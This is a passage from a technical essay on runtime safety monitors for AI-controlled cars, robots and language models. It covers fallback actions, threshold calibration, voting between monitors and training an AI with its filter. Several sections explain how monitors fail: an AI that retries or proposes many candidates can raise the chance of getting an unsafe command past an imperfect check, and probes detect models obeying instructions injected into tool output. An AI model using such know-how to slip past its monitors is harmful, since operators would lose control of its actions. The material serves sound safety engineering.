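In the example, the car starts braking with 45 metres of clear road and a margin of 1 metre. Braking does not enlarge the margin, because the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the clear road ahead. If the AI keeps proposing to accelerate, its command next passes the test after 3.7 seconds, when the car is travelling at 2.5 metres per second with 1.6 metres of clear road left (assuming the brakes release instantly). One cycle later the car is travelling at 2.7 metres per second, the test rejects both accelerating and coasting, and the brakes come back on.

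Engineers use the term "chatter" for rapid switching between the AI and the fallback. It wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. It is predictable, because an AI that was commanding acceleration before the monitor intervened usually does so again when it regains control.

Hysteresis is the usual remedy for repeated switching. The monitor takes control at one threshold and gives it back at a more demanding one. If the car's monitor hands back control only when at least 3 metres of margin would remain, the car stops 1 metre short of the obstacle and stays there until the obstacle moves. Raising the threshold for return reduces the number of switches but makes interventions longer.

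The filter can also avoid sharp switches altogether. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which concerns assistance for racing drivers, criticises filters that wait until V reaches zero and then take over completely, because the interventions are jerky. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, raise a further objection for AI that is still learning. When the filter replaces a command outright, what happens next does not depend on what the AI proposed, so the AI learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. Sha is one of the authors, some thirty years after Simplex. Their system sends a weighted average,

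(1 − λ) × AI command + λ × safe command

with λ rising from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. The averaging also damps the random variation that a learning AI adds to its commands.

Unlike switching, blending can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. If the AI steers left round a tree and the backup steers right, the average goes straight into the tree. Cao and colleagues show that the average of two permitted commands is also permitted, but that doesn't make it safe. Their formula for λ assumes that the margin changes roughly in proportion along the line between the two commands, which isn't true in the tree example. Their method also allows for a hard trigger, which a system with obstacles to steer around would need.

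It may be better to make the AI account for the filter. Hsu and colleagues describe work that added the safety value to a learning system's reward, after which the filter intervened less often.

A latched design keeps the backup in charge until a separate release condition holds. The condition can be the end of a fixed time, a particular state of the machine (the ground-collision system on F-16 fighters waits until the flight path is clear) or a decision by a person who has looked into the cause. Waiting for a person makes sense when the intervention suggests that something is broken, since a faulty AI or sensor will probably cause the same trouble again. But the backup then has to keep the machine safe for as long as the person takes, so a plan that covers only 4.2 seconds must end in a state where the machine can wait safely.

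### When safety depends on the AI after all

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that engineers can't always swap the AI without redoing the safety argument, although everything so far supports the claim that they can. The claim fails for a common monitor design when the monitor has to estimate the state from imperfect sensors.

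If a monitor tests each command separately and wrongly admits 5% of unsafe ones, the risk per cycle is at most 5% when the AI proposes one command per cycle, as in Simplex. But many AI planners produce several candidates, or try again after a rejection, and the system executes the first candidate that passes. If ten candidates are all unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty candidates, it is about 92%. The risk therefore depends on how many candidates the AI produces and how varied they are, even if the AI is not malicious.

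These figures depend heavily on how independent the monitor's errors are. If the monitor makes the same mistake about every candidate, ten attempts are no riskier than one, but if its errors never coincide, the risk rises to 50%. Ten slightly different accelerations judged by the same distance reading add little risk over one, while the risk for ten different routes, each with its own blind spot, is closer to 40%.

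Handing back control also creates retries. While the car in the example brakes, an unlatched monitor judges about 35 more proposals from the AI, nearly all of them unsafe. If it had an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each unsafe proposal, it would have about an 83% chance of accepting at least one. Errors in successive cycles are probably far from independent, but the retries are still a reason to latch, unrelated to comfort.

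To fix this, Wan and colleagues propose reversing the order. The monitor first works out a set of admissible commands from its own observations, without regard to the AI's proposals, and the AI may then execute any command in the set. They prove that the risk of executing an unsafe command under the worst possible AI, even one with access to the true state and the monitor's mistakes, equals the probability that the set contains any unsafe command, so retrying cannot raise it.

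To build such a set, the monitor can estimate a range of possible states and, like the conservative monitor that Or describes, allow only commands that are safe in all of them. The probability of a violation is then at most Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state ever leaves the estimated range during the run, and η covers the remaining risk in the fallback and the rest of the design. The range has to cover all the variables jointly. If thirteen variables each have their own 95% interval and the errors are independent, the true state lies inside all thirteen only 51% of the time. Γ must also hold for any AI, so designers cannot calibrate the range on test runs with one version and then install the next.

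The guarantee also requires that the AI have no route to the actuators that bypasses the check. A rule that skips the check when the AI reports high confidence would create one. Confidence can safely be used to make a filter stricter. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses it to choose from a family of filters in which a more conservative filter never leaves less margin than a less conservative one.

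Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no monitor can escape. Return to the car at 20 metres per second, now with 55 metres of clear road and a surface that may be dry or wet. Coasting for one more cycle needs 46 metres on a dry road and 56 on a wet one, so it is safe only if the road is dry. Let α be the probability that the monitor's set contains an unsafe command when the road is wet, β the probability that it forbids coasting when the road is dry, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the sensors distinguish the two. Then

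α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the sensors cannot distinguish wet roads from dry ones at all, a monitor that permits coasting on 90% of dry roads also permits it on 90% of wet ones. If δ is 0.3, the monitor still permits coasting on at least 60% of wet roads.

This does not make the car unsafe, because the monitor does not need to know whether the road is wet or dry. If the car brakes at once, it stops within 44 metres on a dry road and 54 on a wet one, and it has 55 metres available. Hsu and colleagues apply the same logic to a robot in an unmapped building. If the robot always treats unseen space as occupied and moves only when it could still stop within the space it has seen, it never hits a stationary obstacle, provided it starts at rest and its own position and braking are known exactly. The drawback for the car is that on a dry road it has to stop coasting 10 metres earlier than necessary.

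## Which fallback action to send

After a monitor rejects a command, it still has to send a replacement. For the car approaching an obstacle, hard braking was the obvious choice. A robot arm above a workbench has more options, and the one that looks most cautious may not be the safest. The table lists the usual fallback actions, starting with those closest to doing nothing.

| Fallback action | What must be true for it to be safe | How it typically fails |
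|---|---|---|
| No-op | The system remains recoverable for another cycle without a new command | A movement already under way continues into the hazard |
| Hold position | The present position is safe and the motors can maintain it | The machine stays stuck beside the hazard |
| Controlled stop | There is room to brake, and the motors and their controller still work | The original fault also affects the braking |
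| Power removal | Nothing falls, tips or rolls without power | A load drops, or worn brakes take too long |
| Retreat | The way back is clear | The machine backs into something the monitor does not check |
| Nearest permitted command | The permitted region ends well short of the danger | The machine keeps working along the edge of the region |
| Backup controller | The backup can still recover from the present state | The monitor switches too late, or the backup uses the same faulty sensor |

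### Inaction as a baseline

Research on the side effects of AI often assumes that doing nothing is safe. A side effect is damage that an AI system causes on the way to its goal because its objective doesn't mention it, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed to limit such damage by giving the AI the objective

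U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how heavily change counts against success. As their baseline they chose the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on, and assumed that an AI in that condition has very little impact.

This is reasonable for an AI that has not started anything, but a monitor that sends a no-op interrupts one that is already acting. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) consider a baseline closer to the monitor's situation, in which the AI acts very passively, such as a robot standing still. They also give the main objection, that suddenly stopping may be "anything but passive" if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Like Lindner and colleagues, they suggest using a policy known to be safe instead. Such a policy is much like the backup controller in Simplex.

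Later work nevertheless moved the baseline towards interruption, because comparing with a world where the AI never acted can give it an incentive to undo what it was rewarded for. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls off the end. The vase breaks in the world where the agent did nothing, so after collecting its reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. The stepwise inaction baseline, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes, removes this incentive by comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

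But that comparison is with a no-op in the middle of a task. For the car on the highway, a penalty on every deviation from the baseline would count staying on the road as an impact. *Low impact agency* (2023) extends the objection to any task that needs a sequence of actions and is harmful to interrupt suddenly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, similarly notes that an inaction baseline is easy to specify but causes problems when the default outcome is bad.

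The assumption is still used despite these objections. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline partly because it doesn't penalize inaction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a different default that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. This default avoids assuming that inaction is safe but requires a human who is available and fast enough.

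The objection about the heavy box matters even more for monitors than for side-effects research, because a monitor sends the no-op, while the research uses it only as a standard of comparison. A no-op is a good fallback before a task begins or between self-contained steps. For Amodei and colleagues' robot, that means before it lifts the box or after it puts the box down.

### Holding still and three ways to stop

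Holding position suits a robot arm that is clear of people and obstacles. But if the arm has already pinned somebody's hand against a bench, holding position keeps the hand trapped. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, lists crushing and trapping among the main hazards of industrial robots.

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. The table is based on *Stop Categories*, a page by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots.

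| Stop category | How the robot comes to rest | Power once it is at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately and its mechanical brakes stop it | Off |
| 1 | Its motors bring it to a controlled halt | Off |
| 2 | Its motors bring it to a halt along its planned path | On |

Category 0 removes power, category 1 makes a controlled stop and then removes power, and category 2 makes a controlled stop and then holds position. Engineers who agree that the monitor should "stop the robot" may mean different categories.

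After a category 2 stop, the motors could still move the arm, so the control system has to check that the arm stays still. A robot makes a protective stop when, for example, somebody opens a safety door or interrupts a light curtain. For this stop, *Industrial robots* (2015), guidance from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), requires category 0 or 1, and permits category 2 only if the control system safely monitors the standstill.

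Cutting the power (a category 0 stop) makes the stopping distance harder to predict. In a category 1 stop, the braking distance depends on the robot's load, speed and reach. In a category 0 stop, it also depends on how hot, worn and dirty the brakes are, because the brakes alone stop the robot. Each such stop wears them further, which DGUV considers a safety problem in itself. A monitor that cuts the power should therefore intervene earlier. However, a category 0 stop doesn't need working motors or a working motor controller, so it may be the only stop available if those have failed.

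The machine must also hold its position once the power is off. The EU's machinery rules, on EUR-Lex, require designs in which loads cannot creep dangerously or fall freely, even if the power supply fails completely. Cutting the power is therefore safe on machines designed for it, typically with brakes that close when the current stops. Otherwise a part may fall, and OSHA warns that the loss of pressure from a ruptured hydraulic line can drop a robot's arm on a worker. The EU rules also limit how hard some machines may brake. A machine that lifts people between fixed landings must stop gently enough not to harm them, whatever the load.

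### Stops that end in a fall

As Gao and colleagues point out, freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) studied when a two-legged robot can stop at all. Most humanoids respond to an emergency stop by setting the commanded velocity to zero and relying on the walking controller to bring them to a halt. This works at moderate speeds but can fail during a fast run, in a sharp turn or while both feet are off the ground.

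Long and colleagues trained a dedicated stopping policy for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and tested it in simulation from 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. The robot came to a stable stand in 96.4% of them. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the robot's limit for recovery was around 2 to 3 metres per second. Above that, trying to stay upright can be worse than a controlled fall.

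Their system therefore estimates whether a stop will work before attempting one. One neural network estimates the probability of success and another estimates how close the robot is to an unavoidable fall. If both estimates are favourable over the last few readings, the robot stops. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, so that they only resist movement and the robot goes down without trying to keep its balance. In a separate simulation with 59 motions, including dancing and fighting, they triggered the stop near each motion's riskiest moment. The robot fell in 9 of 510 trials with the motions that the second network rated least dangerous, and in 45 of 50 trials with those it rated most dangerous.

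Long and colleagues report that the test approved only 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and that 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If both figures refer to the 179,650 starts, the test approved only about two thirds of the stops that would have worked. Each rejection in the remaining third would have put a heavy robot on the floor when it could have stayed on its feet, though that may be acceptable when the robot is near people.

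*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) likewise examines which of the states that arise during a task allow the robot to execute an existing emergency-stop routine safely. In both papers, the stop is a manoeuvre that can be completed safely only from certain states, and a monitor should check for those states before relying on it.

### Retreat or a smaller correction?

If a machine can neither continue nor safely stay where it is, the monitor can move it away from the danger. The monitor can also change the AI's command just enough to make it acceptable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways to do this. When the AI chooses from a list of actions, the monitor masks the forbidden ones, and when commands vary continuously, it projects the command onto the permitted set. Small corrections are appealing because they interfere least with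 the task.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, tested this by comparing four fallbacks under the same trigger. The hazard is a short circuit, which can occur when a robot carries something conductive close to both terminals of a charged battery at once. In their simulation, the arm is controlled by OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements and does not learn during the experiment. The arm carries a grocery carton, which stands in for a conductive object, past a battery whose terminals are 50 mm apart and level with the carton's path. An episode counts as hazardous if the carton comes within 20 mm of both terminals at the same time.

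The monitor predicts the carton's position three control steps ahead. Under the main rule, which Cao and colleagues call conjunctive, it rejects a command if the carton would come within 20 mm of both terminals. It then sends one of four fallbacks:

- Holding removes the commanded movement through space, so the arm stays where it is.
- Retreat moves the carton in whichever permitted direction gains the most clearance.
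- Barrier projection looks for a permitted command close to the AI's own, using a condition like that of a control barrier function.
- Sampled search goes through a fixed list of alternatives, from scaled-down versions of the AI's command to a pure escape movement, and sends the first permitted one.

Each condition had 192 episodes, matched so that every fallback faced the same starting situations.

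| Fallback | Hazard rate | Task success | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.269 | 0.448 | none |
| Holding | 0.036 | 0.146 | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 0.016 | 0.427 | 2.0% |
| Barrier projection | 0.141 | 0.469 | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 0.219 | 0.500 | 3.5% |

The robot completed its task in 28 episodes with holding, 82 with retreat, and 86 without a filter. Holding was also no safer than retreat, with 7 hazardous episodes compared with 3.

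The monitor also intervened ten times as often with holding as with retreat. The trigger was the same, so the difference must come from what happened after each intervention. Holding leaves the arm and the carton in place, so the frozen model receives almost the same camera image and probably proposes almost the same movement, which the monitor rejects again. Retreat changes the scene, and the model's next proposal starts from a position with more clearance.

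The two small corrections did not get stuck in this way, but they left 27 and 42 hazardous episodes. Cao and colleagues attribute these to the carton lingering at the boundary of the permitted region. A minimal correction preserves as much of the original movement as possible, so the carton may keep approaching the terminals in smaller steps. If it has 8 mm of clearance to spare and each correction may use up half of what remains, successive corrections can leave 4 mm, 2 mm and 1 mm. When Cao and colleagues let barrier projection use up 90% of the remaining clearance instead of half, the method's hazard rate under another rule rose from 0.109 to 0.177. Under the conjunctive rule, the boundary is also the 20 mm line that defines the hazard, so there is no margin for errors in the prediction, which ignores any rotation of the carton.

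The small corrections may have helped even less than they appear to in the table. Cao and colleagues also report that retreat reduced the hazard rate by about 0.20 and barrier projection by 0.063. Those reductions imply that the hazard rate with no filter was about 0.21 rather than 0.269. If so, sampled search made no difference. Under a second rule, which forbids coming within 10 mm of either terminal, the hazard rate with sampled search was 0.359, higher than with no filter.

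The choice of rule mattered much less than the choice of fallback. Cao and colleagues tested the conjunctive rule, the either-terminal rule and a combination of the two. With retreat as the fallback and a suitable margin for each rule, hazard rates were between 0.016 and 0.021, and success rates were between 0.427 and 0.443. Under all three rules, success rates were about 0.3 lower with holding than with retreat.

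Cao and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a second OpenVLA model, which carried a bowl. Its unfiltered success rate was 0.594 and its hazard rate 0.094. Retreat lowered the hazard rate to 0.031 under the conjunctive rule and 0.062 under the either-terminal rule. Holding, barrier projection and sampled search all left it at 0.094 under the either-terminal rule. They conclude that the fallbacks rank the same way with both models. The hazard rates support this, but holding and retreat had the same success rate under the either-terminal rule, 0.562, so the large loss of success from holding did not recur. Holding intervened on only 3.7% of steps here, which suggests that the arm seldom got stuck.

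In a further test, the battery was in a new place in every episode, with margins that Cao and colleagues had fixed beforehand.

| Fallback (combined rule) | Hazard rate | Task success | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.115 | 0.755 | none |
| Holding | 0.021 | 0.542 | 16.5% |
| Retreat | 0.005 | 0.703 | 1.5% |
| Sampled search | 0.026 | 0.745 | 2.4% |

Holding again did poorly, but sampled search did much better than before. It kept nearly all the successes and left 5 hazardous episodes, compared with 22 without a filter and 1 with retreat. This is probably because the monitor now intervened at 30 mm from the two terminals, while the hazard threshold stayed at 20 mm, so a carton could linger at the monitor's boundary without causing a hazard. Small corrections may therefore be acceptable when the boundary is far enough from the danger, but this test also changed the layout,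 so it can't confirm that.

These results come from a simulation with no electrical model, in which the monitor received exact positions and sizes. Retreat also had an advantage, because Cao and colleagues defined the hazard as closeness, and retreat is designed to increase distance. Backing away is less obviously right for a robot that might spill a hot liquid or is holding up one end of a beam. The retreat in this experiment also accounted only for the terminals, not for a person who might be standing behind the arm.

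### Handing over to a backup controller

A retreat lasts for one command, and then the AI makes its next proposal. A full backup controller can instead carry out a whole manoeuvre, such as taking the carton round the battery and setting it down on a clear part of the bench. This avoids getting stuck and lingering, but the backup needs more information than the other fallbacks, including where the bench is clear.

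A backup controller can also share the AI's mistakes about the world. When Cao and colleagues gave the monitor a wrong carton size, with a typical error of 10 mm, the hazard rate with retreat and the either-terminal rule rose from 0.016 to 0.120. An error twice as large in the positions of the terminals raised it only to 0.094. Errors in the terminal positions are independent and can partly cancel out, but underestimating the carton's size makes every clearance look larger than it is. A backup controller that relied on the same size estimate would make the same error, even if engineers had carefully verified its software.

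### Fallback ladders

No single fallback is always available, so designers often arrange several in an ordered list, or ladder, and the system moves to the next when one is infeasible. Some of the systems above have short ladders. The humanoid stops if it can and otherwise lowers itself in a controlled way. The system using barrier projection held position in the 9.0% of its interventions where it found no acceptable correction.

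Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a longer one. In their design, a planner proposes 8 or 16 short sequences of actions, and fixed rules about the robot's geometry, movement and braking remove the unacceptable ones. If none is left, the robot uses this ladder:

1. Stop, with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in which the robot may operate.
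2. Reverse along the recent path to the last state that offered an acceptable action.
3. Plan again, with more candidates, a shorter horizon and more variety.
4. Ask a person to take over by remote control, and log what the robot observed.

The robot is supposed to try these steps in order until one succeeds. Zhong and colleagues assume that stopping is always possible, so a robot that followed this rule literally would never get past the first step. The order makes more sense if the robot stops first and then uses the other steps to resume the task. Assuming that the robot can always stop is plausible for a slow wheeled robot but not for a humanoid running at 3 metres per second. The third step also has the problem with retries that Wan and colleagues identified, because more candidates, and more varied ones, give an imperfect monitor more chances to accept a bad one.

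Gao and colleagues prioritize fallback responses that do not rely on failed components. Their examples of responses are a corrected action, controlled deceleration, a separate brake and power removal. If the motor controller has failed, the first two are unavailable, so the monitor should apply the brake immediately.

Trying one option after another takes time. A warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 12 centimetres for every tenth of a second the monitor spends on an infeasible option. The last resort should therefore be ready before the monitor tries anything else, like the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex. The monitor should also stop searching while there is still room to carry out the last resort.

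A robot that has reached a safe state may still be unable to continue its task. Gao and colleagues distinguish between removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task, and resuming the task. An arm that has retreated from a battery is safe, but it may have no permitted route to where the carton should go. Zhong and colleagues want developers to report how often a robot reaches each step of its ladder of fallback actions alongside its collision rate, because a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping is of no use.

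## What substitution costs in lost service and added risk

Besides reducing service, a fallback can itself cause harm, as when a car brakes hard for no reason and the driver behind runs into it. Unsafe commands are usually rare, so even an accurate monitor tends to replace many more good commands than bad ones. A small risk in each fallback can then add up to more harm than the monitor prevents.

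### Counting the harms

Suppose an AI issues N commands, of which a share p are unsafe. The monitor detects a share d of the unsafe commands and raises a false alarm for a share f of the safe ones. Each fallback action has a probability q of causing harm. If every unsafe command that gets through causes one harm, the expected number of harms is

N[p(1 − d) + q(pd + (1 − p)f)]

The term p(1 − d) covers the unsafe commands that the monitor misses. The rest multiplies the interventions, justified or not, by the risk of each one. Without a monitor there would be Np harms, so the monitor helps only if

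q < pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The fallback has to cause harm in a smaller share of its uses than the share of interventions that are justified. If one intervention in fifty is justified, the fallback has to cause harm less than once in fifty uses.

In a hypothetical example, an AI issues a million commands, 1 in 10,000 of them unsafe, and a monitor detects 99% of the unsafe commands and wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe ones. The monitor replaces 99 of the 100 unsafe commands and about 5,000 safe ones, so 98% of its roughly 5,100 interventions are false alarms. If q, the probability that a replacement causes harm, is 0.1%, about 6 harms remain instead of 100. If q is 5%, there are about 256, and the operator would do better to switch the monitor off. The break-even value of q is about 1.9%.

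At q = 0.1%, 5 of the 6 remaining harms come from fallbacks triggered by false alarms. Halving the false-alarm rate would therefore prevent 2.5 harms, while detecting every bad output would prevent only 1.

The lost time depends almost entirely on the fallback. If each intervention is a five-minute stop, the machine loses 425 hours, which is more than the 278 hours it would spend working through a million commands at one per second. If each is a 0.1-second hold, it loses less than nine minutes.

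The formula uses a single q for all interventions, but the fallback is more likely to fail when an intervention is justified, because the situation is already dangerous. If the fallback fails in 10% of real emergencies, that adds about 10 harms to the example, though the monitor is still well worth having. The formula also counts all harms equally, although a bump from behind should count for less than a collision with a pedestrian. The value of f depends on the fallback as well as the monitor. In the battery-recycling experiment, holding still led to ten times as many interventions as retreating under the same trigger. Finally, interventions can do more harm together than separately, because a whole fleet stopping at once can block roads that a single stopped car would not.

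### A measured case: finding the runway

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) named three of these quantities in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Safety gain corresponds to pd, the dangerous cases the monitor catches. Residual hazard is p(1 − d), the dangerous cases it misses, and availability cost is (1 − p)f, the safe cases it rejects.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of all three for a neural network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the system's design range. Another looked for images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edge detail. A third compared the network's internal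 signals with those it had produced when it was right. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejections justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unusual images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal signals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three in series | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

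Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, which sounds useful. But they rejected 41% of all images, and a monitor that rejected 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Random rejections would be justified 20% of the time, and two of the monitors barely exceed that. (This is a little unfair to the check on operating conditions, which is supposed to reject an image from outside the design range even if the network happens to get it right.)

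Dario and colleagues also tested images with added fog, blur, noise or brightness. The monitor for unusual images left no errors under the stronger levels of defocus blur and noise because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable for rare conditions but conclude that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems.

### Where to set the alarm threshold

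Most monitors score each command, and someone has to choose the score at which the monitor intervenes. Under the harm formula, if a command has a probability r of being unsafe, letting it through causes r expected harms and replacing it causes q, so the monitor should intervene when r is greater than q. If q is 0.1%, the monitor should replace even a command that is 99.8% likely to be safe. Lost service raises the threshold for r to 0.2% if the operator considers a thousand stops as bad as one harm.

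Few monitors produce scores that are trustworthy as probabilities, so engineers usually choose an acceptable error rate and calibrate the threshold on test data. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this for language models. Their monitor scores a text as the model writes it and raises an alarm the first time the safety score falls below a threshold. To limit the risk of interrupting a safe text to ε, they choose the most sensitive threshold for which

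(n/(n + 1))·R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe texts in the test data and R the share of them that the threshold would have interrupted. With 99 safe texts and a limit of 5%, the threshold may interrupt at most four. This keeps the risk within the limit on average over possible sets of test data, but one unlucky set can still give a bad threshold. A stricter version keeps the risk within the limit for, say, 95% of such sets, and it needs more data.

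*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the minimum number of independent safe cases needed to check a monitor's false-alarm rate as log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and δ is the acceptable chance of being wrong about it. If both are 5%, the minimum is 59, because a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would get through 59 safe cases without an alarm slightly less than 5% of the time. For the 0.5% false-alarm rate in the example above, with δ still at 5%, the minimum is 598.

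The same method can limit missed detections instead, but this requires unsafe cases, which are scarce. By the same reasoning, showing that a monitor misses at most 1% of unsafe commands requires at least 299 of them. If 1 command in 10,000 is unsafe, the AI would issue about 3 million commands before producing that many. Engineers would probably have to create unsafe cases artificially, and the guarantee would then apply only to those cases.

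Gao also found that the false-alarm rate differs greatly depending on whether it is counted per step or per task. If errors are independent, a rate of 5% per step becomes 40% for a ten-step task and 64% for a twenty-step task. The per-task rate is the one that affects the operator if a single alarm stops the whole task. The same arithmetic applies to the AI's repeated attempts to get an unsafe command past the monitor, except that repetition there reduces safety instead of service.

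Calibration also fails if the AI's tasks differ from the test data. Gao tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations to predict whether it would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. Another of these monitors ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time, which is usually considered good, but at the threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt.

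A better threshold can't make up for a poor score. When Schirmer and colleagues allowed their monitors to interrupt about 30% of a model's correct solutions to mathematics problems, the monitors that used scores from a separate checking model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those that used the model's own confidence in its words caught only about half.

### Voting between channels

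Engineers can reduce both kinds of error by using several monitors, or channels, and letting them vote. In a two-out-of-two arrangement, a command goes through only if both channels approve it. In two-out-of-three, it needs two approvals. (Some engineers count votes to intervene instead. This makes no difference to two-out-of-three but reverses the meaning of two-out-of-two, so it is worth asking which they mean.)

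The table applies these rules to the illustrative example. It assumes that every channel has the same detection and false-alarm rates, that errors are independent, and that q = 0.1%.

| Arrangement | Unsafe commands missed | False alarms | Expected harms | Lost to five-minute stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 | 5,000 | 6.1 | 425 hours |
| Two-out-of-two: either can object | 0.01 | 9,974 | 10.1 | 840 hours |
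| Both of two must object | 2 | 25 | 2.1 | 10 hours |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.03 | 75 | 0.2 | 15 hours |

Two-out-of-two misses almost no unsafe commands, but it causes more harm than a single channel because it prevents only one more accident while adding about 5,000 fallbacks, each with a risk of 1 in 1,000. It causes less harm than the single channel only if the risk per fallback, q, is below about 1 in 5,000, so it suits machines for which stopping is nearly harmless. Two-out-of-three requires a third channel and misses slightly more unsafe commands than two-out-of-two, but it has less than a hundredth of the false alarms and causes far less harm.

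The third channel also helps when one channel breaks and rejects everything. A two-out-of-two system then stops until somebody repairs it, while a two-out-of-three system keeps working, although either healthy channel can stop it on its own. If the broken channel approves everything instead, a two-out-of-two system relies on its one healthy channel, while a two-out-of-three system intervenes only if both healthy channels reject the output.

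These advantages depend on the channels' errors being independent. If a tenth of each channel's errors are common to all three, perhaps because they use the same camera, two-out-of-three voting produces about 560 false alarms instead of 75, and expected harms rise from 0.2 to 0.8. This is still better than one channel, but most of the remaining errors are shared, so voting cannot remove them.

Voting also depends on the channels checking for the same danger. The three runway monitors check for different dangers, so Dario and colleagues let any one of them reject an image. The monitors' errors were close to independent, and a two-out-of-three vote would have caught only about 11% of the network's errors.

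### Training the AI with its filter

The remaining variable is p. If the AI proposes fewer unsafe commands, the monitor intervenes less often. Keeping the safety filter on while the AI learns is one way to reduce the number of unsafe commands it proposes.

The idea goes back at least to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017). They generated shields from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen, and used the shields during reinforcement learning. The shielded systems performed at least as well as unshielded ones in every test and usually learned better. The main drawback was that the designer needed an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

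*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that systems trained with a shield did better than systems that received one only after training. An AI that learns without a shield may settle on a strategy that depends on unsafe actions, which a shield added later would block. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the filter used in training blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones, the AI eventually does as well as the best policy that obeys the safety rules.

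Real filters are not ideal, and the experiments from 2026 are more mixed. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They trained the filter first, then trained the playing policy with it in place, and kept it for the matches. In a simulated tournament against eight alternatives, their robots won 76.5% of games and avoided safety violations in 90.0%.

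Four of the alternatives learned the game and the safety rules together without a filter. The other four were the same policies with the filter added only for the matches. Adding it raised the share of games without violations by up to 22 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7 points. In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter lowered the win rate for three of the four methods, in one case from 68.1% to 46.0%. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had never learned to work with the filter, so in some situations they kept proposing actions that it rejected. Against a human opponent, the robot trained with its filter succeeded in 7 of 10 trials in each role, and the best alternative succeeded in 5 as attacker and 6 as defender, but these samples are too small to settle much.

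Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, using a simulated drone that learned to fly through narrow mazes by imitating an expert controller. Each entry below is the number of flights, out of 108, that reached the goal.

| Training examples | Trained with filter, filter on | Trained without filter, filter added | Trained without filter, no filter |
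|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 102 | 102 |

Training with the filter helped a great deal when there was little data, but with more data it did slightly worse than adding the filter after training. A policy that already imitates the expert closely probably gains less from training with the filter.

In the first row, none of the 108 flights without a filter hit a wall, so adding one prevented no collisions, and 30 fewer flights arrived. On a larger set of mazes, the same policy hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights without the filter and in none with it. In at least one maze, the filtered drone stopped safely at a bend and would never have finished. Its sensor readings stopped changing, so the policy repeated its proposal, and the filter reduced that proposal to zero acceleration each time.

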